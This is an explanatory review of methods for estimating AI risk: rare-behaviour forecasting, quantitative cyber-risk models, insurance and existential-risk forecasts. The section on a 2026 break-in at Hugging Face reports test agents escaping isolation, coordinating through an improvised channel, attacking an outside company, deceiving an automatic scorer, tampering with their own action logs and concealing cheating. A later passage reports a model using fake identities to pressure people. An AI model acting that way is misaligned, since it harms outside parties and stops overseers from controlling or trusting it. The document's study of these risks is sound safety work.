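A developer might test a model on a thousand prompts before releasing it to users who send billions. The test will probably miss a dangerous answer that comes up once in a million prompts, but users will encounter it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from the same number of test prompts.

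Researchers can measure how close each prompt came to causing a failure. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so they can calculate its chance of producing a particular harmful answer even if it never does. Jones and colleagues call this the prompt's elicitation probability. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few much larger ones account for much of the risk. They provide information about failures that have not happened, as near misses do at a nuclear plant.

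Let q(n) be the elicitation probability of the worst prompt that one should expect among n prompts. Extreme value theory suggests that for large n

−ln q(n) = C n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line, which the researchers fit to the ten worst prompts in the test and then extend. Suppose that the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 prompts has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −ln q by 0.75:

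| Number of prompts | −ln q | Chance that the worst prompt causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 1 in 49 |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure and would not know that a prompt with a 1 in 49 chance was likely to turn up later.

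Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's models, using prompts that asked how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and some were much further out. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

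The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of prompt as the testers did. People who want to misuse a model will change their prompts until something works, and Jones and colleagues did not test for that. They also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while going from a thousand prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Within those limits, the method improves on counting failures.

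Test prompts differ from real ones, so OpenAI uses real conversations. Before releasing Sol, it took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It forecast, for example, that about 8.6 per 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. When it used the same method to reproduce GPT-5.5's known rates, the typical error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer behaviours. However, past conversations do not cover situations that nobody has yet put a model in.

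### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that can use tools and work through a long task without a person directing each step. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could exploit security flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to see the agents' full ability. It had meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another.

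According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and entered parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they improvised, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, while Sol had a smaller part and Astra had none.

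The two reports explain the attack differently. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked, because many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. METR's investigators had only six days on site and relied on AI to read most of the records, so the question is not settled.

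OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Response or conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Agents continued to do both in later runs |
| 26 June | METR reported that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour | METR found it reassuring that these faults were visible |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents using an internal service in ways they should not | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
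| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of that service | OpenAI shut it down, fixed the known flaws and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 9 July | OpenAI reported that Sol could not complete attacks on well-defended targets in tests | OpenAI rated Sol High, not Critical |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on these signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. As with the eroded O-rings, people had seen the warning signs but had not worked out what they implied. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise in early July how significant the messages between agents were.

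The break-in does not prove that OpenAI's rating of Sol was wrong, because another model did most of the work and Sol agents reused methods and passwords that other agents had shared. But METR found that the group reached goals its members probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. A test of one agent working alone would not have measured what the group could do.

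The agents' decisions were also linked, which makes most calculations of rare events unreliable. Of 533 agents using the message channel before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. If each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking an outside company and decided independently, the chance of ten or more attackers among 533 would be less than one in a billion. The shared channel was a common cause, like the single fuel tank that supplied both generators. Forecasts from separate prompts, such as those of Jones and colleagues, do not allow for one agent's behaviour changing another's.

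OpenAI took some of its most useful measurements only afterwards. It searched the records of the experimental model's training runs and found that cheating and attempts to get around the test system's limits had both increased during training. It also found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cyber test. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message channel. The test's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible, so before July someone could have examined how agents behaved on them.

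In June, METR had praised OpenAI's system for reading models' chains of thought, but OpenAI had used it mostly on staff's everyday coding work and less on research and testing. The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the automatic scorer, but OpenAI did not discover the attack by reading that reasoning. Some agents also tampered with the records of their actions. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the records it examined and could not rule out larger ones that were harder to detect.

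After the incident, OpenAI repeated the cyber test with the instructions and controls it uses in its products. In early results, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. This is encouraging for customers, but it also means that the same model can look a hundred times safer or more dangerous depending on the test conditions, so a reported rate should come with a description of those conditions.

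According to a news article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, found that Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake online identities to try to pressure people into approving malicious changes to a public software project.

### New rules and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has since replaced part of the judgement that failed on 27 June with a rule. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if its monitors raise a serious alert and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and does not depend on whether the person on call finds the alert worrying. It still works only for behaviour the monitors recognise. According to The Decoder, METR also wants outside researchers to investigate such incidents, including whether particular training runs caused the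 behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the break-in and the results for Astra to a need for stronger safeguards during training, before any release decision. A model can do harm while its developer is still measuring its capabilities, so a threshold that applies only at release comes too late for some risks.

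In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These tests measured what the model tended to do as well as what it was able to do. If a retrained version strays less often, it may have become safer or just better at recognising the tests. To tell which, OpenAI would need other evidence, such as the training records it examined only after the July break-in.

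## Risk models and insurance for harm caused by AI

AI companies' capability thresholds do not estimate how much harm a model is likely to cause. A model that can break into computers causes damage only if somebody uses it for that, the attack works and the victim loses something. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has tried to put numbers on those steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's method, which adapts probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to AI.

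### From a test score to expected damage

The method has six steps. First, analysts choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. In cybersecurity this gives about 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are realistic, have been common in the past and are likely to change with AI. Second, they break each scenario down into the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes a year, the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and the damage a successful attack causes. Third, they estimate these numbers for a world without AI, using past incidents and published statistics.

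Fourth, they choose a measure of AI ability, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can run on a new model. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each level of ability would change each number. The analysts might ask how likely a criminal group would be to complete a certain stage if it had a model that could solve one particular benchmark task but nothing harder. Finally, they combine the answers:

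expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of overall success is the product of each stage's chance of success, given that the stage before it succeeded. The table shows an invented scenario with three stages.

| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
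| Chance of success, first stage | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Chance of success, second stage | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Chance of success, third stage | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $78 million | 3.9 |

The expected damage almost quadruples, although no single factor doubles. Analysts can also divide the increase among the factors by taking the logarithm of each multiplier. The higher chance of success accounts for 43% of the increase, the extra attempts for 30%, and the extra attackers and the greater damage for 13% each. A defender could use these shares to decide what to work on first.

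Once experts have given estimates for several levels of AI ability, analysts can use a new model's benchmark score to look up its risk without consulting the experts again. But no data link benchmark scores to the success of real attacks, so the estimates for a world with AI rest entirely on judgement.

To show how uncertain the result is, the analysts ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the chance that the true value lies between those two. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each quantity from the expert's range, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so the estimates of an expert who expects AI to help attackers at every stage are not averaged out by those of an expert who expects the opposite.

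### Nine models of cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each, one made up of hacking puzzles from competitions and the other of real flaws that companies had paid people to find.

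The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine accepted. They worked on only one scenario, in which an organised criminal group attacks a small company and demands a ransom. Each expert had to estimate ten numbers at each of five levels of AI ability, discuss these 50 estimates with the others and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model in place of the experts.

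With AI as capable as the best models of October 2025, estimated damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase, because AI could already help write personalised emails and collect information about victims. The estimates were significantly higher still for a future AI able to do every task in both benchmarks. The researchers did not find that AI consistently helped either unskilled or skilled attackers more. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change.

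Estimated damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransom attacks on large companies. The language model had argued that the AI of 2025 would get in the way of skilled attackers or mislead them. However, part of the fall came from the way the method turns ranges into averages. For quantities such as damage, it uses

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the damage per attack without AI is most likely $0.5 million but could be anywhere from $0.1 million to $5 million, with an average of about $1.2 million. If an estimator then says that AI raises the most likely figure to $0.6 million, but gives a range of only $0.3 million to $0.9 million, the average falls to $0.6 million. The calculated risk halves even though the most likely figure rises by a fifth. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the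 baseline, so the two falls are poor evidence that AI makes those attacks less harmful.

The human experts' estimates for the small-company scenario were extremely spread out. Their average increase in risk was above the middle half of the simulated results. A few very high estimates can raise an average this much. If eight of nine experts expected the risk to double and the ninth expected it to rise a hundredfold, the average would be a thirteenfold rise, and an official who used it would mostly be relying on the ninth expert.

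Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI with no working safeguards, which makes the estimates too high if safeguards stop some attackers. They also leave out any improvement in defences. On the other hand, they ask experts for averages, which could make the estimates too low because people find it hard to allow for rare, enormous losses when estimating an average. The nine scenarios cover only part of cyber crime, so their sum would not be its total cost. The figures for "current" AI are a year old, and OpenAI has since rated a model Critical for cybersecurity.

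### Language models in place of experts

The researchers gave Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles and asked it to make estimates as each of them. In the scenario that the human experts had also studied, its probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times Claude's. Claude supplied the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios, so those results may be too low.

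Its answers also varied less than the humans', perhaps because the five profiles were too similar. It sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, although the researchers had told it that such an AI could also do all the easier tasks.

The human experts made mistakes too. One gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as people who knew the limits of their knowledge might. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts did this much more than others.

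Agreement between the two sets of estimates would not prove either accurate, because nobody knows the true values. In an earlier test, which Murray and colleagues mention, the language model agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts, so the groups differed from each other. Cooke's method could test both people and language models by scoring them on questions with known answers. When AI models are asked how dangerous AI is, more capable ones may also recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and bias their answers, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

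The researchers had more success when they tested whether an expert would notice bad numbers. They asked a cybersecurity specialist to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The specialist objected to all three. The test was small, and it concerned attacks without AI, with which the specialist had experience.

### Bands of risk and networks of causes

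Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, think exact probabilities are unrealistic for events with no record, and use bands instead, each covering roughly a factor of ten. An assessor places every risk in a band for likelihood and a band for severity, from marginal harm to a global catastrophe. A table converts the pair into one of ten risk levels, and a report card collects the results. To estimate likelihood, they suggest multiplying three probabilities:

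P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm results, if someone misuses it)

If these are 90%, 1% and 10%, the answer is 0.09%, which falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Bands show that the estimate is rough, and unlike "low" or "moderate" they have a definite meaning. But an estimate near the edge of a band can easily fall in the wrong one. If the true chance of misuse in this example is 2%, not 1%, the risk belongs one band higher. A threefold error will move an estimate into a different band about half the time.

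The two methods also look for dangers differently. SaferAI's analysts choose a few scenarios and study them in detail. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors go through a list of the system's abilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect, and ask what could go wrong with each. This should find more unfamiliar dangers, but the estimate for each one is much rougher.

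Jackson and colleagues describe a third proposal, which uses a Bayesian network to decide whether an AI system has crossed a threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, and analysts can update the whole diagram when new evidence arrives. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a new model makes a certain kind of attack practical. The model then passes a test that 80% of models with that capability would pass, but only 20% of others. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to 31%. If the officials have agreed in advance to order an audit at 25%, they must now order one.

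OpenAI acted on Astra when it "could not rule out" a dangerous ability, and a rule like this would replace that phrase with a number. The network can also include defences, which SaferAI's models leave out, but it needs a lot of information. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, has 1,024 combinations, and in principle somebody has to supply the event's probability for each. An ordinary network also cannot represent feedback, such as defenders responding to an attack and attackers then changing their methods.

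### Objections from a workshop

Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. The group that wrote the report includes developers of each of the three methods, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problems.

One objection is that analysts cannot list in advance all the ways a general-purpose AI system might cause harm. Nuclear analysts cannot prove their lists complete either, but a reactor has a fixed set of parts and one purpose. People can use the same AI model for millions of different purposes, and it may do things its developers never considered. Workshop participants therefore suggested that many current estimates are lower bounds on the total risk. If so, a high estimate is a reason to act, but a low one cannot show that a system is safe. However, an estimate that ignores defences may not even be a lower bound, because it could be too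 high for the scenarios it does include.

Another objection is that the numbers in a model depend on one another. An AI that is good at one stage of an attack will probably be good at others. In the invented scenario, suppose that each of the four main factors (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result could be wrong by about a factor of four, ranging from $19 million to $311 million. If all the errors go in the same direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of sixteen, ranging from $5 million to $1.2 billion.

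SaferAI's method accounts for some of this by using one expert's answers in each run and by linking the chances of success to the same benchmark scores. As Murray and colleagues acknowledge, it does not account for more criminals taking up a type of attack once it becomes profitable. Modelling every such link would require many more estimates, since five numbers form 10 pairs and ten numbers form 45. The extra detail could make the result less reliable, because each new link would be another guess.

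An alternative is to ask experts to estimate the total damage directly, allowing for these effects themselves. Murray and colleagues accept that experts may consider factors that a list of stages misses. But two experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, and nobody can tell from the totals where they disagree.

The workshop's most serious objection was that there is no agreed way to check these models. Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but there have been no AI catastrophes, and the models are meant to prevent them. The participants suggested checking parts of a model instead. For example, anyone whose risk model relied on forecasts of how well novices with AI would do in a laboratory could now correct it with the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues.

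The modellers' main reply is that people can correct an assumption only if someone has written it down. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model predicting a tenfold rise in damage from cyber attacks. If records collected in the same way each year show no rise, the model is probably wrong, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This is a good argument for modelling common crimes, but it is weaker for a biological attack or a loss of control over AI, because years without a disaster would fit almost any estimate.

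The modellers also cite the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Regulators stopped trusting its numbers but kept its method, which is encouraging for the use of explicit models to find weak points. However, the reactor analysts had failure records for valves and pumps, while AI modellers have far fewer measurements. For now, AI risk models are more useful for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether a total risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and checking whether they rank the safeguards in the same order, even if their damage estimates differ.

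### What the European Union requires

Companies that provide the most advanced AI models in the European Union must assess and reduce "systemic" risks under its AI Act. They can sign a Code of Practice that explains how to comply. The Code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each of these risks, signatories must model how the harm could happen, estimate its probability and severity, and test the AI model's abilities. The EU has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

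The Code calls for methods that are at least "state of the art", but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define the term and that experts have not agreed on what it means. The Code also does not require numbers. A company may express its estimate as a probability distribution, a score such as "moderate", or a table that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". A company could therefore estimate a risk as required and still give officials nothing to compare with a numerical limit.

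The vague wording could also make the duty stricter over time. In a post on an AI safety research forum, Jan and Charbel (2025) argue that if outside researchers publish better risk models, companies will in theory have to use them, because the state of the art will have moved. This depends on officials being willing to judge one method better than another, which is hard when nobody can test either against real disasters.

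### What insurers will cover

Many insurers have tried to avoid the largest AI risks, which makes it harder to learn the size of those risks from what insurers charge. Premiums could otherwise be useful evidence, because insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that three American insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry.

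Some insurers sell cover for AI, but the limits are small compared with the losses from a catastrophe. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has advertised up to $50 million of cover for losses caused by AI agents. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. By comparison, California's law on advanced AI classes damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic.

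Insurers are cautious mainly because one fault in a widely used model could affect all its users at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. On average, it will pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $14 million. If they all come from one fault in a model that every company uses, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

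Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, has studied a similar problem, whether cyber risk can be insured. In 2015 he and two colleagues compared cyber risk with a standard list of conditions for insurability. For example, losses should be random and independent, the insurer should be able to survive the largest possible loss, and customers should be able to afford the premium. Using records of 994 cyber losses, they found serious problems with linked losses, scarce data and customers who knew much more about their own security than the insurer did.

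By those conditions, an insurer should be able to cover a shop whose chatbot promises customers the wrong discount. Such mistakes are fairly common and usually small, and one shop's mistake need not affect other shops. A fault shared by thousands of companies fails the condition of independence, and a disaster that costs more than the insurer owns fails the one on the largest loss. Most policies for a single developer would fall between these cases, and whether an insurer accepts one will depend heavily on the policy's payout limit.

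Insurers may refuse to cover a disaster even if it is unlikely. When the United States wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s, insurers could offer only about $60 million of liability cover per reactor, because they lacked the money and the data to cover a very large loss, whatever its probability. In 1957 Congress agreed to cover a further $500 million and limited the companies' liability to the total.

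### Pricing written disasters

Underwriters, who decide whether to insure something and at what price, could estimate AI risks even if they would not cover them. *Dark Speculation* (2025), by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues, proposes using such estimates to inform decisions rather than to sell policies. One group would write detailed accounts of possible AI disasters, including how each could start and what might stop it. Underwriters would then separately estimate the probability and cost of each disaster. Officials would combine the estimates into a distribution of possible losses, and the process would start again with new scenarios.

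Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters is sensible, because people who have invented a disaster may come to find it too plausible. The writers could also include disasters with no precedent, which a model based on past attacks would miss. Insurers already do something similar when they estimate their losses from a specified hurricane or earthquake, but they have records and physical models to help estimate its probability. For AI, underwriters would have to rely on much the same evidence as SaferAI's experts. Their experience in pricing uncertain losses does not show that they can judge the probability of an unprecedented event.

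A detailed story can mislead underwriters. Each added detail makes a scenario less probable, but often makes it easier to imagine, so it seems more likely. An underwriter might give "an AI system causes a long power cut" a chance of 1 in 1,000, then give the same chance to a vivid account of one particular power cut, although it is only one of many ways the event could happen. Adding up such estimates would exaggerate the risk, and the total would still leave out disasters that nobody wrote about.

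The underwriters' figures would be market prices only if the underwriters had to sell cover at them, and it can be hard to infer the probability of a loss even from a real premium. Suppose an insurer sells $1 billion of cover against an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $1 million a year. If the insurer has to set aside the full $1 billion, and its investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the premium rises by $50 million to $51 million, before other expenses. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the premium would still be $50.1 million. An insurer with many unrelated risks can back them all with the same capital and charge less, but that works badly for AI losses that might happen together.

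A premium also leaves out any harm that the insurer would not have to pay for. If a disaster costs $1 trillion and the policy pays at most $1 billion, the premium reflects only the first thousandth of the damage. It leaves out deaths for which no court would hold the developer liable, and it leaves out a collapse of civilisation, because no insurer would be left to pay claims.

Differences between quotes might be more informative than the quotes themselves. Officials could ask underwriters to price the same disaster twice, once for a developer that can shut down its agents within minutes and once for a developer that cannot. If several underwriters independently gave the first developer a much lower price, officials would have some evidence that the safeguard was worth requiring, even if the underwriters disagreed widely about how likely the disaster was.

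## Probabilities of an AI catastrophe

Risk modellers and underwriters estimate the damage from one AI disaster at a time. Many officials and researchers also want a single overall figure for the chance that AI will kill much or all of humanity, often called "p(doom)". There are no past cases to count, so the figure has to come from judgement. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, lists estimates of the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster that run from 0.0005% to 10%, a factor of 20,000. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the 10% estimate, from Toby Ord, also covers disasters that leave survivors but destroy humanity's long-term prospects.

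### Where the numbers come from

Some people split the question into steps and multiply the probabilities, much as engineers do in a PRA. Hadshar quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimates for the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that it will be possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically, and an 80% chance that people will then have strong incentives to use it. He put the chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than attractive but power-seeking ones at 40%, and the chance that the power-seeking ones will then do something like $1 trillion of damage at 65%. The product is 13.5%. He thought a little over a third of those cases would end in an existential catastrophe, or about 5% overall. Each figure is a judgement, and small changes in all of them can change the product a lot. If all four were ten percentage points lower, the product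 would be 6%, and if they were ten points higher, it would be 25%.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates allows the steps to be uncertain by several factors of ten and gets a best estimate of 1.6%. Bates argues that averages mislead in such cases, and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. For example, if someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the middle value is 1% but the average is 3.7%, nearly all of it from the highest figure. The average is still the right figure for deciding how much to spend on protection, because a one in three chance of a 10% risk alone amounts to a 3.3% risk.

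Surveying experts is a quicker way to get estimates. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and their median estimate was about a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point to criticism that respondents may differ from non-respondents. Most of the researchers who received the survey did not reply, and those already worried about AI may have been more likely to do so.

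### The tournament of 2022

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a different kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included roughly equal numbers of superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first made forecasts alone and then joined groups of their own type. Later, the organisers had superforecasters and experts try to persuade each other.

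The organisers offered prizes for good written reasons. For questions about years after 2030, they also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting the others' answers. The table gives the median forecasts about AI.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
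| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction by 2030 about 200 times as likely. If humanity survives until 2030, both groups' forecasts for that year will look almost perfect despite this difference. The participants stopped updating all these forecasts a month before ChatGPT was released.

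Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since no result that could prove them wrong was due for decades.

The participants who were best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth, the median chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, although that group included only five experts. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this. Superforecasters scored better because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may know one another from earlier tournaments. Reciprocal scoring also cannot expose a mistake that everyone shares, since a participant who expects others to make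 it will score well.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields either. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted the full report's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also quoted its dropout rates, which were 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. The same readers noticed that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. A member of the institute's staff replied that this probably affected the tournament's participants less, because they had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

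### Why discussion did not close the gap

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, quotes estimates of 25% for the "concerned" group and 0.1% for the sceptics, a 250-fold difference. The institute's abstract gives 20% and 0.12%, about a 170-fold difference. The two pairs probably come from before and after the discussion, and if so, the gap barely narrowed over weeks of argument.

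The groups differed in what they accepted as a good reason. According to Lohn, the concerned participants gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually come slowly. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

People who interpret evidence in the same way can still disagree widely if their initial estimates were very different. Suppose both groups see an event that they agree is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. By Bayes' rule, an estimate of 20% would rise to 43%, but one of 0.12% would rise to only 0.36%. After five such events, a sceptic who started at 0.12% would reach 23%. Evidence could therefore settle the dispute eventually, but only if both sides agreed beforehand on what counted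 as evidence.

### What the first results can show

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

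| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four events were not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models led to all of them. If they amount to a single event, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of two to four. If they had been independent, the factor would have been about 65, the product of the four ratios.

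The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The real price was $7.50. Experts may simply expect faster progress in their own fields, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Neither group beat a simple rule that extended recent trends, though the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

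The institute found almost no correlation between a participant's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of any long-term risk, so the results do not show whose figure for 2100 to trust. More questions of the same type may not help much. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. If both sides expect similar events by 2030, those events cannot show which side is right.

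The early questions test one part of the estimate, how soon very capable AI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AI that can fully replace human labour exists by 2070. Under that condition, the median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. A superforecaster who now considers such AI certain by 2070 should therefore move to about 1%, a sixth of the experts' figure. The rest of the disagreement is about what such AI would do, which none of the resolved questions tested.

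### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, think governments should ignore these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a number to a sceptic only with a reference class, a theory or a forecasting record, and that all three fail here. They say there is no reference class for an AI catastrophe, and no theory from which to calculate the risk, as there is for asteroids. A forecaster's record doesn't help either, they argue, because nobody can measure skill at estimating very small risks. On reference classes, titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk, but only for today's AI.

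They support this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only 1 question in 100. On those questions the forecaster without this limit gains about 0.01 in the logarithmic score, so the gain averaged over all questions is about 0.0001. Luck changes scores far more than that, and its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. Detecting the difference would therefore take about 100 million questions (1/0.0001²) with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

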